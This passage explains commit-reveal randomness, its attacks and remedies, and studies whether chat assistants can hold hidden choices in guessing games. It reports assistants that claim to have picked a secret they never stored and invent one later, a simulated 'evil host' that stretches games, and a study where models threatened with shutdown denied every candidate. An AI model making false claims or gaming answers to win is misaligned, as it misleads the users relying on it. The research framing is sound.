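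*A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) describes such a protocol for random draws in courts. Each stakeholder hashes an identifier for the draw together with the salt and the share, so a commitment made for one draw won't open in another. Stakeholders sign their commitments and reveal their shares only once they hold valid commitments from everyone else.

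One honest participant is enough to make the result fair if everyone reveals. Suppose Carol picks her share *h* at random from twenty equally likely values, and let *S* be the sum of all the other shares. Applicant *t* wins only if *h* + *S* leaves the same remainder as *t* when divided by 20. Whatever *S* is, exactly one of Carol's twenty possible shares does that. Every applicant therefore has a 1/20 chance of winning, even if all the other participants conspired to choose their shares.

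The argument requires *S* to be independent of *h*. Hiding stops the others from choosing their shares based on Carol's, and binding stops them from changing their shares after she reveals, but neither stops them from copying her commitment. If Dave is the only other participant, he can publish Carol's commitment as his own without knowing what it contains, wait for her to reveal, and then reveal the same share and salt. The sum is then 2*h*, which is always even, so the odd-numbered applicants can't win. Putting each participant's name inside the hash prevents this, because Carol's hash won't open under Dave's name.

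If applicant 9 takes part and picks a share with a good random number generator, they don't have to trust the agent or anyone else about the shares. A lucky number isn't random enough, and neither is a number from a chatbot, which is likely to pick some numbers more often than others. An outsider has less assurance, because the participants could all collude to choose the result.

### The last-revealer problem

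The proof assumes that everyone reveals, but the commitments do not force anyone to do so. The last participant to reveal already knows every share, so they can work out the result and stay silent if they dislike it. For this reason, *SoK: Public Randomness* by Kavousi, Wang and Jovanovic distinguishes unpredictability from resistance to bias. A single honest share makes the result of a commit-reveal protocol unpredictable, but the last participant to act can still bias it.

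Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin this way, Alice wants heads, and the rule is to start again if somebody fails to reveal. Bob reveals first, so Alice knows the result before she reveals. If it is heads, she reveals. If it is tails, she refuses, claiming that her connection dropped, and they toss again. Her chance of heads is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. If the protocol allows her *k* refusals, her chance is 1 − (1/2)*ᵏ*⁺¹, which is above 96 per cent for *k* = 4.

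In the college's draw for one winner among twenty, suppose a friend of applicant 4 reveals last and can refuse to reveal once. This raises applicant 4's chance from 5 to 9.75 per cent, the same as if the agent had drawn twice in private. Other participants can see the refusal, unlike a private redraw, but Choi points out that they can't distinguish this attack from an honest participant going offline.

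Another rule is to leave out the missing share and add up the rest. This comes up as the natural question about commit-reveal in a talk by the cryptographer Dan Boneh, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Verifiable delay functions*. The rule is worse than restarting. Suppose Alice and Bob flip a coin by adding their shares and dividing by 2, where a remainder of 1 means heads and 0 means tails. Alice can always get heads by committing to 1 and waiting for Bob to reveal. If he reveals 0, she reveals her 1. If he reveals 1, she stays silent, and his 1 alone gives heads. In a draw among twenty, five colluders could commit to 1, 2, 4, 4 and 8. Once everyone else has revealed, they can add any number from 0 to 19 to the total by choosing which shares to reveal, so they can pick the winner.

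A third rule is that whoever refuses loses. This works well for the car, because Alice gains nothing by disappearing if Bob then gets it. But in a draw with many participants, a friend with no stake can refuse in order to help another participant, and an honest participant whose phone dies loses their chance.

Blum described this problem in a footnote, in which Alice dislikes the result and claims that Bob never sent his guesses. Blum proposed that both parties sign their messages, so that if either has proof that the flip had begun, a judge can make them finish it.

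### Cleve's limit

More rounds of messages reduce the last revealer's advantage but can't remove it. Cleve proved this in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986) for two parties who flip a coin by exchanging messages. In each round, Alice sends one message and then Bob sends one. If one of them stops responding, the other must still announce a result. In any protocol with *r* rounds where honest parties always agree on the result, one party has a practical way to cheat that shifts the other's result at least 1/(8*r* + 2) away from an even chance. That is about 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds and 0.12 for a hundred.

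A player can cheat just by quitting at the right moment. At each point in the protocol, both players have a fallback coin, the result they would announce if the other quit. Before any messages, the two fallbacks are independent, so if they are fair they agree half the time, and by the end they always agree. The protocol has 2*r* messages, so at least one of them must raise the chance of agreement by 1/(4*r*) or more. Around that message, one player's fallback already reflects information that the other's doesn't. That player can look at their own fallback, then quit either at once or one step later, depending on whether they like it. Cleve listed 4*r* + 1 cheats, nearly all of this kind, and showed that their average bias is at least 1/(8*r* + 2), so at least one of them has at least that much bias.

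Cleve also described a protocol that limits how much a player can bias the result by quitting. The players flip many coins in turn and take the majority, so a player who quits can bias only one coin. With 101 coins, a single coin decides the majority only when the other hundred split evenly, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√*r*, and as Beimel, Omri and Orlov recount in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, no one improved on this for more than two decades. In 2009, Moran, Naor and Segev matched Cleve's limit for two parties.

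The same kind of limit applies to larger groups when at least half the participants may be cheating. A protocol can do better only by changing one of the assumptions, and the published remedies do this in different ways.

### Deposits

One remedy is to have everyone hand over a deposit with their commitment and lose it if they don't reveal. Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin for £1,000, and Alice loses on tails. If she sees that the result is tails, she can refuse to reveal and get a second toss, which is worth £500 to her because she has an even chance of winning. If the deposit is more than £500, refusing loses her money on average.

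The calculation depends on knowing what the result is worth to everyone. It works for a lottery with a fixed prize, but a college place has no agreed price, and people may use a public random number to settle bets that its organisers don't know about. Ethereum's RANDAO, which relies on validators losing a reward if they withhold, has this problem, and Bonneau lists withholding there as profitable.

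Choi describes other drawbacks. The rule has to punish honest people whose connection fails, because nobody can tell them from cheats, and an attacker might block someone from revealing. In the simplest designs, the deposit needed for fairness also grows with the square of the number of participants.

Economically Viable Randomness requires a deposit of only one coin per secret. Any group of more than two-thirds of the participants can compute the result, so it can still be computed if a few participants fail. To discourage groups from computing it early, the scheme pays an informer *n* coins, where *n* is the number of participants, and takes everyone else's deposit. Anyone who joins such a group therefore risks being reported by another member. The scheme assumes that cheating can never earn more than *n*/3 coins, which is again hard to guarantee when the result matters outside the protocol.

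### Recovering the missing values

Another remedy uses secret sharing to let the other participants reconstruct a missing share. Secret sharing splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them are enough to recover it, and any smaller number reveal nothing about it.

Suppose Alice's secret is 7 and she wants any two of Bob, Carol and Dave to be able to recover it. She picks a random step, say 5, and does all her arithmetic modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. She privately gives Bob 7 + 5 = 12, Carol 7 + 10 = 17 and Dave 7 + 15 = 22. If Alice goes silent, Bob and Carol can subtract their pieces to find the step, 5, then subtract it from Bob's 12 to get 7. Bob alone learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a step that would have given him 12. The three pieces lie on a straight line. Schemes that need more than two pieces to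 recover the secret use curves instead.

In a full protocol, every participant commits to a share and also sends pieces of it to everyone else. Participants must be able to check their pieces, since a dishonest sender could distribute invalid ones. Schemes with public verification attach proofs that outsiders can check too. If a participant then refuses to reveal their share, enough of the others can combine their pieces to recover it.

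This protection requires enough honest participants. If any three of five participants can recover a secret, the draw survives two refusals, but three colluders can read everyone's secrets before the reveal. If they do so before making their own commitments, they can choose the result. Raising the threshold to four stops those three, but then two refusals can block recovery. The traffic also grows quickly, because *n* participants exchange about *n*² pieces, which is 400 for twenty participants and a million for a thousand.

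### Making the result slow to compute

The last revealer has power because they learn the result in time to act on it. A verifiable delay function prevents this. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (2018), by Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, defines it as a function that takes a set number of sequential steps to compute, but whose single correct output anyone can check quickly. The best-known designs repeatedly square a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Each squaring needs the previous result, so adding more computers doesn't speed up the calculation.

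With a delay function, participants don't need commitments. In the Unicorn protocol, as Choi describes its modern version, they publish their random values before a deadline. Someone hashes all the values together, runs the delay function on the hash, and derives the result from the output. If participants have ten minutes to publish and the function takes an hour, the last to publish can see every other value but can't work out in time how their own would affect the result. One honest value is enough to prevent the other participants from controlling the result, even if they all collude.

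A related design, Bicorn, keeps the commitments but makes them breakable by a long computation. The result is available at once if everyone reveals, and if someone refuses, the others run the computation to open the commitments. A participant who withholds their value while everyone else reveals will learn the result before the others do, but cannot change it.

Participants have to wait for the result, and somebody has to run the slow computation. The guarantee also depends on an estimate of how fast the fastest hardware is. In the ten-minute example, a machine six times faster than the organisers assumed would give its owner the last revealer's advantage again. Some versions also have a secret shortcut. If the divisor is a product of two primes, anyone who knows the primes can skip most of the squaring, so participants have to trust that whoever made the number has deleted the primes. The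 mathematics is also newer than that behind hashes and signatures.

Delay functions avoid Cleve's limit because the cheater in his attack must compute a fallback result before deciding whether to quit, and the delay makes that take too long. Bonneau and three co-authors proved in 2025 that a draw needs some form of delay to stay fair when at least half the participants may cheat. Ball, Christ and colleagues proved the converse in *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions* (2026), showing that delay functions are enough even when all participants but one cheat.

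### Promises, commitments and escrow

In everyday speech, a commitment is a promise to do something, such as the agent's promise to the college that it will draw fairly on Friday. Nothing prevents the agent from breaking that promise. A cryptographic commitment is narrower and much harder to break. It fixes a value but does not oblige anyone to reveal that value or act on it, which is why the last-revealer problem exists.

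Game theorists use "commitment" in a third sense. A commitment device changes what people are able or willing to do later by removing an option or making it less attractive. A general who burns the bridges behind his army openly commits it to fight. Escrow, where a third party holds money until agreed conditions are met, is a common example. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, list commitment devices among the systems that AI agents will need. They use the term for tools that enforce agreements between agents, such as a commitment to carry out a task.

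Deposit schemes use both a hash and escrow. The hash stops Alice from changing her number, which escrow alone can't do, but it can't make her reveal the number. Escrow can make her pay if she doesn't reveal it.

### "Provably fair" gambling

Online casinos have made one form of commitment familiar to ordinary players. LegalBison's *What Is Provably Fair in Online Gambling* and Chainlink's *What Is Provably Fair Randomness?* describe the same basic scheme. LegalBison is a licensing consultancy, and Chainlink sells random numbers to blockchain programs.

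The casino generates a secret server seed and shows the player its hash. The player supplies a client seed, which can be any string. For each bet, the casino hashes the server seed, client seed and a counter that goes up by one each time, and a fixed rule turns the hash into a dice roll or a card. Later the casino reveals the server seed. The player checks that it matches the hash shown at the start, then recomputes the results and compares them with the recorded ones. Only the casino has to commit, because the player's seed comes second. *Game-Theoretic Randomness for Blockchain Games* (2019) describes a version in which the player and the casino both commit to secret numbers.

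SatoshiDice, a Bitcoin betting site, was an early example. According to *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026), it combined a hash with a server secret and ran them through SHA-512, and the first four bytes of the output decided the bet. Players still had to trust the site to some degree, because it kept the secret hidden until after the bet. The miners who add transactions to Bitcoin's public record also had some influence over the hashes.

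If the recomputed result matches the recorded one, the casino didn't change its seed after showing the hash, and the result followed from the two seeds and the counter. LegalBison writes that a match means the round was fair, but the casino could have chosen its seed after learning the player's. Many players will leave the client seed at whatever the website suggests. If the casino picks both seeds, it can try thousands of server seeds in private and publish the hash of one that produces a losing streak. A player can prevent this by changing the client seed after seeing the hash.

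In this scheme, the casino has all three inputs once the client seed arrives, and can compute every result until the seeds change. Chainlink's claim that neither the player nor the operator can know the outcome in advance is therefore wrong about the operator. The casino's advance knowledge may matter little in a dice game against the house, but in a game between players, such as poker, an employee who read the seed could tell a friend what cards were coming.

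The casino is also in the last revealer's position. If it sees that a player is about to win a large amount, it can report a fault and cancel the bet. A player with screenshots could complain, but the hash can't force the casino to honour the result or pay. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, can help with payment. In a 2018 consultation on cryptocurrency gambling, the Malta Gaming Authority described contracts that hold a player's stake in escrow and pay out according to the result. It required operators to be able to switch off such a contract if they found a flaw in its code.

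The checks also don't test whether the odds are good for the player. A roulette game with 37 numbers that paid 30 to 1 instead of the usual 35 to 1 would pass all of them, but the house would keep about 16 per cent of each stake on average instead of 2.7 per cent.

This is partly why regulators have not accepted the player's own check as a substitute for inspection. Malta's consultation allowed provably fair methods but still required an independent body to certify the random number generator. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *RTS 7* requires operators to be able to show with high confidence that their generators and game results are "acceptably random". Certification covers the odds and the quality of the generator, which a player can't judge from a few bets. But it can't show which code ran on a particular night, as the Hot Lotto draws proved. A published hash of the seed would have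 given players in those draws something to check.

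## Whether a chat assistant can be held to a hidden choice

A commitment fixes a hidden value, so somebody must have that value and store it until the reveal. An online casino keeps its seed on a server. People who ask a chat assistant to host a guessing game, run a quiz or hold a reserve price in a negotiation usually expect it to think of something and remember it, as a person would.

### What it means to have picked a number

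Suppose a user asks an assistant to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. The assistant replies "Done", and when the user asks for the number some turns later, it answers 7. In an ordinary chat, nothing made the number 7 until that last reply. The model starts again from the transcript at every turn, and the transcript held only the request and the word "Done". Conversations with identical transcripts leave the model in the same state, so if one user gets 7 and another gets 3, the difference arose when the software sampled the final answer.

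*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chat assistant may not have settled on an object when it plays twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions about it. To test this, the user gives up, asks for the object, and then uses a button to regenerate the answer a few times. The assistant will sometimes name a different object that also fits everything it has said, whereas a person who had thought of a piano would say piano every time.

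Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, turned this into a classroom exercise for physics students. In one game, after Gemini 2.5 Flash had agreed that its object was man-made, Tufino asked it 16 times, with the same history each time, whether the object was relatively small. It answered yes 14 times and no twice. The game ended at a lamp when continued from a yes and at a car when continued from a no.

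A model can also give a stable answer to the reveal question without having made a choice. GPT-4o nearly always answers 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10, so in most games it would probably say it had picked 7. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) uses a game of rock, paper, scissors to distinguish a hidden choice from a habit. A model has made a hidden choice only if something not determined by the visible text has narrowed its later answer to one option. A fixed habit doesn't count, because it would be the same in every game and an opponent could learn it.

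Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested the difference on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He told them to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. In another version, the prompt gave the secret, for example index 8, and the models put about 99.9 per cent of their probability on it. When he had the software sample a choice and wrote it into the history, the models kept to it in about 99 per cent of cases. So replying "DONE" did not create a hidden choice in these models, though they kept to a choice very reliably once it was written somewhere they could read.

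In an earlier study, *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly pick one of ten numbers and answer questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked which number the model had picked. GPT-4o's answer changed after 43 per cent of turns, and at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues describe this as a drifting belief, but Shkolnikov argues that the models may never have held a belief about the number. In his own tests, models showed similar drift when they had no written choice and almost none when they had one. His reading seems better, particularly since Luo and colleagues also found that the problem went away when they put the target number in the prompt.

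If an assistant has picked a number from 1 to 10 and answers truthfully, it will say yes to exactly one of the ten questions "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on. When each question is asked in many separate conversations, the ten rates of "yes" should therefore add up to 1. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on 17 models from 2024 and 2025, with each question asked 200 times. For eleven of them the sum was below 0.05, because they said no to almost every number. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, but this was probably luck, since its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Even a sum of 1 would be weak evidence of a hidden choice, because a model that said yes at random one time in ten would get the same result.

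### Where an assistant could keep a secret

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines each place where a deployed assistant stores information. The model's weights are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation. The transcript changes, but the user can read it. Servers also cache intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. They compute this cache entirely from the text and the weights, so it contains nothing that the text doesn't and can't serve as a private memory. Long-term memory features, such as ChatGPT's saved memories, store facts about the user, who can inspect them.

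That leaves hidden reasoning, the text that many models write before they reply. A model can write a secret there, but many services delete the reasoning at the end of each turn. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a game from November 2025 in which the secret changed between turns. The researchers asked Gemini 3 to host Hangman, where the host picks a secret word and the player guesses its letters. According to its reasoning summary, Gemini chose GALAXY. When the player asked whether there was an A, the summary for that turn gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini answered that there was no A.

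### The impossibility theorem

Baldelli and colleagues formalized the problem as a theorem. In a private state interactive task, the assistant privately chooses a secret from some set at the start, then answers each message by a fixed rule that depends on the secret and the conversation so far. In Hangman, the secret is the word, and the rule is to show where the guessed letter occurs in it. A public-only chat agent draws each reply at random from a distribution π(· | *H*, *x*), where *H* is the visible conversation so far and *x* is the new message. The distribution can be anything that depends only on *H* and *x*.

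The theorem concerns two properties that a host should have. Hidden-state consistency means that every reply follows the rule for a single fixed secret. Public underdetermination means that the visible conversation still fits at least two secrets until the game is effectively over. Under the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both.

One turn of Hangman is enough to prove this. Suppose the board shows four letters, with A in second place and E at the end, and that both GAME and LAKE fit everything so far. The player guesses M. If the secret is GAME, the agent must put an M in third place, and if it is LAKE, the agent must say that there is no M. The visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent's probability of giving each reply is also the same. An agent that always gives the same reply is therefore always wrong for one of the words, and one that varies its reply is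 sometimes wrong for both. It could avoid the error only if the conversation contained something that distinguished the words, which the player could also see.

The argument holds only if the secret can vary between games with the same visible history. An agent that used PLANET in every game would answer consistently without ever writing the word down, because its "choice" would be stored in its weights. But anyone who had played once would know the answer. This exception is plausible. When Baldelli and colleagues made models reveal their words, GPT-OSS 120B named "planet" most often, GPT-OSS 20B favoured "python" and Qwen3 235B favoured "apple".

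Under the theorem, a public-only agent can still avoid contradicting itself by always giving a reply that fits at least one remaining word. But it can't answer from a particular word that it chose at the start.

### The fork test

To test whether a model had settled on a secret, Baldelli and colleagues had a scripted player play four turns against it and then copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch the player asked for the secret. In each of the others it asked whether the secret was a particular candidate that fitted the conversation so far. There were usually five candidates, including the one the model had revealed when asked. A model with a real secret should confirm that one and deny the rest.

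The test used Hangman and a simulated diagnosis, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a medical student asks about symptoms. Students could use a chatbot this way, and if the patient's illness changed halfway through, they would learn the wrong lesson without noticing.

A run that doesn't pass can fail in four ways:

- leakage, where the model reveals the secret in the conversation before anyone asks for it
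- over-confirmation, where it confirms its own secret and at least one other candidate
- state substitution, where it denies the secret it revealed and confirms a different one
- all denial, where it denies every candidate.

They then gave the models somewhere private to write. One version kept all of the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn. Another gave it a working memory, a short block of notes that the user doesn't see and that the software puts back into the prompt at every turn. Either the model decided when to update the notes, or a separate step updated them after every reply. The table shows the percentage of 50 runs that passed, with notes that the model rewrote in full at each update.

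| Task and model | No private memory | All reasoning kept | Notes, model decides when | Notes, updated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 50 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 72 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 78 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 66 | 46 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 54 | 50 | 96 |
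| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 82 | 26 | 56 |

In Hangman, the models almost always failed without private memory, but three of the four passed more than 90 per cent of the time with notes updated at every turn. The result didn't depend on where the conversation forked. When Baldelli and colleagues forked GPT-OSS 120B's games after two, four, six or eight turns, it passed 8 to 18 per cent of the time without memory and 96 to 98 per cent with it.

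The diagnosis results are more mixed. Qwen3 32B did badly with every kind of memory. One of its main failures was leakage, in which it told the student what illness it had, and a private place to write doesn't prevent that.

Baldelli and colleagues also tried four existing memory systems, which save parts of the conversation and retrieve them later. None passed more than 14 per cent of the Hangman runs. One of them, Mem0, had stored notes that the user wanted to guess the letter H and had six lives, but it had not stored the secret word, because neither side had said it. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that such systems are no better than having no memory system. That is a little too strong for the diagnosis task, where Mem0 raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26 to 50 per cent.

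Without a secret, GPT-OSS 20B mostly denied every candidate, while GPT-OSS 120B tended to confirm several in Hangman and deny all of them in diagnosis. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) uses another fork test and treats denial of every candidate as deception, but a model with no secret can do the same. When the prompt included a warning that the model would be shut down if it lost, Qwen-3-235B denied every candidate in 42 per cent of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27 per cent. When the prompt included only an explanation of how the model could lose, the figures were 0.3 and 1.3 per cent, and with no mention of losing they were zero. GPT-4o never denied every candidate.

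The warning clearly changed the answers, but "deception" is harder to establish. Marioriyad and colleagues made the model write down its selected object with every reply, so there was a recorded choice to lie about, unlike in an ordinary chat. But the model could have written a different object in each branch, and the score counts only the denials. A model that confirmed every candidate would also score zero for deception, so GPT-4o's zero doesn't show that it kept to one object.

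Passing the fork test is good evidence to a researcher, who can open the notes and see the word "planet", but the player in the chat can't see them. The model can also rewrite the notes at any turn, so even with private memory it could change its secret halfway through the game and leave notes that show only the new one.

### Bulls-and-Cows

In Bulls-and-Cows, the host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and the player tries to guess it. After each guess, the host gives a plus score for digits in the right place and a minus score for digits that are in the number but in the wrong place. If the number is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2. The first digit can't be zero, so there are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible numbers.

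That is few enough for a computer to check all of them after every answer. Kocakir and Ugurdag used this to find the exact turn at which a host contradicts itself, when no number fits all the answers any more. The fork test can't do this because it covers only a single moment.

The host's answers quickly narrow the possibilities. Against an honest host, a player who always guesses a number that is still possible typically has 3,864 numbers left after one guess, 542 after two, about 54 after three and 5 after four. By then, most of the answers a host could give would contradict earlier ones. A host that has the number only has to compare digits, but a host without it has to work out at every turn which answers are consistent with all the earlier guesses and answers.

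Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated four hosts that have no secret number:

- The memoryless host gives an answer that would be plausible if the current guess were the first of the game.
- The mixed host respects the history on some share of turns and ignores it on the others.
- The superposition host always respects the history. At each turn it picks a random number from those still possible and gives the answer for that number.
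- The evil host also respects the history, but always gives the answer that leaves the most numbers possible.

The memoryless host had contradicted itself in 12 per cent of games after two turns, 79 per cent after five and all of them by the seventh. Even a mixed host that respected the history on 95 per cent of turns contradicted itself in 12 per cent of games, and one that respected it on only 80 per cent of turns did so in 41 per cent. A contradiction is permanent, because later answers can't bring back a number that an earlier one ruled out.

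### Five games with ChatGPT Voice

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice, the spoken version of ChatGPT. A laptop read out each guess in a synthetic voice, ChatGPT answered on a phone, and an experimenter typed in the score. The laptop's program chose each guess at random from the numbers still possible, so "+5, you win" was always consistent with the earlier scores.

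ChatGPT told the player in every game that it had picked a number, and in every game it contradicted itself.

| Game | First contradiction | Numbers still possible just before | Final claim about the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn 4 | 3 | 12450, which contradicts 8 of its 8 answers |
| 2 | turn 5 | 2 | 46780, which contradicts 5 of 6 |
| 3 | turn 5 | 30 | 63751, which contradicts 4 of 5 |
| 4 | turn 7 | 1 | 34785, which contradicts 5 of 7 |
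| 5 | turn 6 | 2 | said that it had forgotten |

Until the contradiction, a player would have had no reason for suspicion, because the set of possible numbers shrank about as fast as with an honest host. In game 4 the first six answers left only one number, 73685. The program guessed it, and ChatGPT scored it +2. In game 5 ChatGPT gave the score +1−3 five times in a row.

Kocakir and Ugurdag found that their mixed host best matched these games when it respected the history on about 30 per cent of turns, though any figure up to 60 per cent was plausible. This rough estimate comes from five games and assumes that errors on different turns are independent, which may not be true of a real model.

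### Never inconsistent and never committed

A better model might keep track of its answers perfectly. It would then behave like the superposition host, and its games would look the same as honest ones. In the simulation, games with the honest host and games with the superposition host both lasted 5.92 guesses on average.

The two hosts also match exactly in theory. Suppose an honest host draws its number at random. Given the answers so far, its number is equally likely to be any of those still possible, so the chance that it answers +2 next is the share of those numbers that would score +2. The superposition host picks one of the same numbers at random and answers for that one, so its chance of answering +2 is the same. This holds at every turn, so every possible game has the same probability with either host. The player therefore can't tell from the answers whether the host had a number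 from the start or ended up with whatever was left.

A host that hasn't fixed its number can still run an equally fair game if it keeps choosing at random, but it is free to stop, as the evil host does. In a smaller game, the host is supposed to think of a number from 1 to 8, and the player guesses one number at a time. Against an honest host, the player needs 4.5 guesses on average. The evil host says no until only one number is left, so the player always needs eight, and every answer is consistent with the number the host reveals at the end.

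In Bulls-and-Cows, the evil host lengthened the average game by 41 per cent, from 5.92 guesses to 8.37, and only 2 of its 300 games ended before the eighth guess. If the player pays for each guess, or wins a prize for finishing within seven, the host nearly always beats them without giving an inconsistent answer. A host could use the same freedom to help a friend by picking answers that leave few possible numbers.

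A player who finds a contradiction can therefore show that the host is faulty, but consistent answers don't show that it is honest. An uncommitted host is like a speaker in the college's draw who calls out their number last, after hearing the others.

### Commit-Score-Reveal

Kocakir and Ugurdag's remedy takes the secret and the scoring away from the language model. Their protocol, Commit-Score-Reveal, has seven lines:

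1. A server draws the number and a 128-bit salt from a cryptographic random number generator.
2. It stores both in a sealed slot that belongs to this game, and gives the model a game identifier and the hash of the salt and number.
3. The model tells the player that it has locked a number and reads out the first eight characters of the hash.
4. For each guess, the model and server carry out lines 5 and 6.
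5. The model puts the guess into a standard form and, in a spoken game, reads the digits back for the player to confirm.
6. It sends the guess to a scoring tool. The server checks that the guess is valid and computes the score, and the model only reads it out.
7. When the player wins or gives up, the server releases the number and salt. The player's app checks them against the hash, and the server deletes the slot.

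Lines 1 and 2 supply the missing secret, a number that exists outside the transcript. The random number generator also removes the model's bias toward certain choices, such as "planet". The server writes the slot only once, so the number can't change during the game, whereas a number in a private notebook could. The model has no tool for reading the number before the end, so a player can't coax it out of the model.

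Line 3 deals with the evil host by using a hash to fix the number before the first guess, when the evil and superposition hosts could still settle on any number. Line 5 is for misheard digits.

Line 6 is there because a model that knows the secret can still score badly, whereas ordinary code compares two five-digit numbers without error. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions about a hidden object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games, even when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on.

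Line 7 prevents a number from being invented at the end, since a number that doesn't match the hash fails the check. A matching hash shows only that the number didn't change, so a dishonest operator could lock a real number and still read out false scores. To rule that out, the player has to rescore every guess against the revealed number. Kocakir and Ugurdag write that the commitment makes the evil host detectable, which is true if somebody does this rescoring.

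The eight spoken characters are also much weaker than the full hash because they carry only 32 bits. A cheating operator could find a salt that makes a different number match them after about four billion tries, which a good graphics card can do in seconds. The player needs the whole hash, which Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest showing in the app.

Like the online casino, the operator still knows the secret and can refuse to reveal it, and nothing shows that the server drew the number at random. Kocakir and Ugurdag argue that current services have the tools to run the protocol, but didn't try it with a live assistant.

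They also mention the lighter option of putting the secret in a message that only the model sees. Shkolnikov's 99.9 per cent result suggests that the model would keep to it. But the model would still have to do the scoring itself, the player might talk it into revealing the number, and nobody outside could verify that the message was there from the start.

### Assistants that keep their reasoning

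Kocakir and Ugurdag tested only one product, ChatGPT Voice, on one account, on one day and in one language. They left ChatGPT's memory feature on, so a later game could in principle have drawn on an earlier one. The games are public and anyone can check the scoring, but five games with one product are not enough to establish how other assistants behave.

The bigger limit is that some newer models keep their earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, earlier reasoning stays in the context by default in its API for some models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models. OpenAI lets developers send earlier reasoning back to the model, and for some models offers a setting that carries it into the next turn. A model that can reread its own reasoning, where it wrote "the word is GALAXY", is not a public-only agent, so the theorem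 doesn't apply to it.

Baldelli and colleagues' results suggest that keeping a model's reasoning in context would work fairly well for a simple game. Models that kept all their reasoning passed 82 to 98 per cent of the Hangman runs, though they used about ten times as much context as models that kept short notes. The method works only if the model writes the secret down, and an app may handle reasoning differently from the programming interface. Kocakir and Ugurdag could find no documentation of whether ChatGPT Voice keeps its reasoning. It is still unknown whether training could give a model a private memory.

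Keeping the assistant's reasoning between turns would solve the consistency problem but give the player no evidence of a fixed choice. The player would see the same messages from an assistant with GALAXY in its notes, a superposition host and an evil host.

### Claiming a choice that doesn't exist

If an assistant announces that it has chosen a number but has stored none, the announcement is false. Kocakir and Ugurdag raise this as a question of honesty. ChatGPT did this in all five of their games, and in four of them it made up a number when the player asked for it. Huang and colleagues call such statements "false promises".

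Baldelli and colleagues found the same thing in ordinary text chats with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in November 2025. All three agreed to host Hangman, drew the blanks and answered when asked whether the word contained an A. None admitted that it had no word until the user paused the game and asked whether the word was written down anywhere. Gemini then offered to start again and publish a hash of the word. A hash alone would not have fixed the problem, because Gemini would still have needed somewhere to keep the word.

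These false statements don't show that the assistants meant to deceive anyone. Shkolnikov warns against reading a hidden motive into a false report, and a simpler explanation here is that hosts say "I've thought of a word" at the start of Hangman. Baldelli and colleagues add that training tends to reward bluffing over admitting that the model can't do something. But the motive makes little difference to anyone who relies on the statement. In a party game, the harm is limited to a spoiled evening. If the assistant is supposed to hold the hidden answer in a prize quiz, the players are competing over an answer that it hasn't chosen, and it may choose one only after seeing who has guessed what.

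In game 5, ChatGPT replied that it had forgotten its number. That was closer to the truth than making one up, but the player had already spent the whole game trying to guess a number that never existed. Kocakir and Ugurdag argue that an assistant should admit it has no number before the first guess. An assistant with no tool and no private memory can say that it has no way to hold a secret choice, and offer to guess instead.

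## Verifiable random functions

A hash commitment stops an online casino from changing its seed, but the casino still chooses the seed. A verifiable random function (VRF) removes that choice. Only the holder of a secret key can compute the function, and its random-looking output comes with a proof that anyone can check. Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced VRFs in a 1999 paper. According to Chainlink's *Verifiable Random Function (VRF)*, Micali later launched Algorand, a blockchain that uses a VRF.

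In the college's draw, the agent would apply the function to a fixed description of the draw and use the output as the seed.

### Definition

Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, give the exact steps that programmers need. The document, also known as RFC 9381, comes from the Internet Research Task Force and is informational, so it isn't an official internet standard. It describes a VRF as a set of algorithms:

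- Key generation produces a secret key and a matching public key.
- Evaluation takes the secret key and an input, which can be any text, and returns an output and a proof. The same key and input always give the same output.
- Verification takes the public key, the input and the proof. It returns either "valid" and the output, or "invalid".

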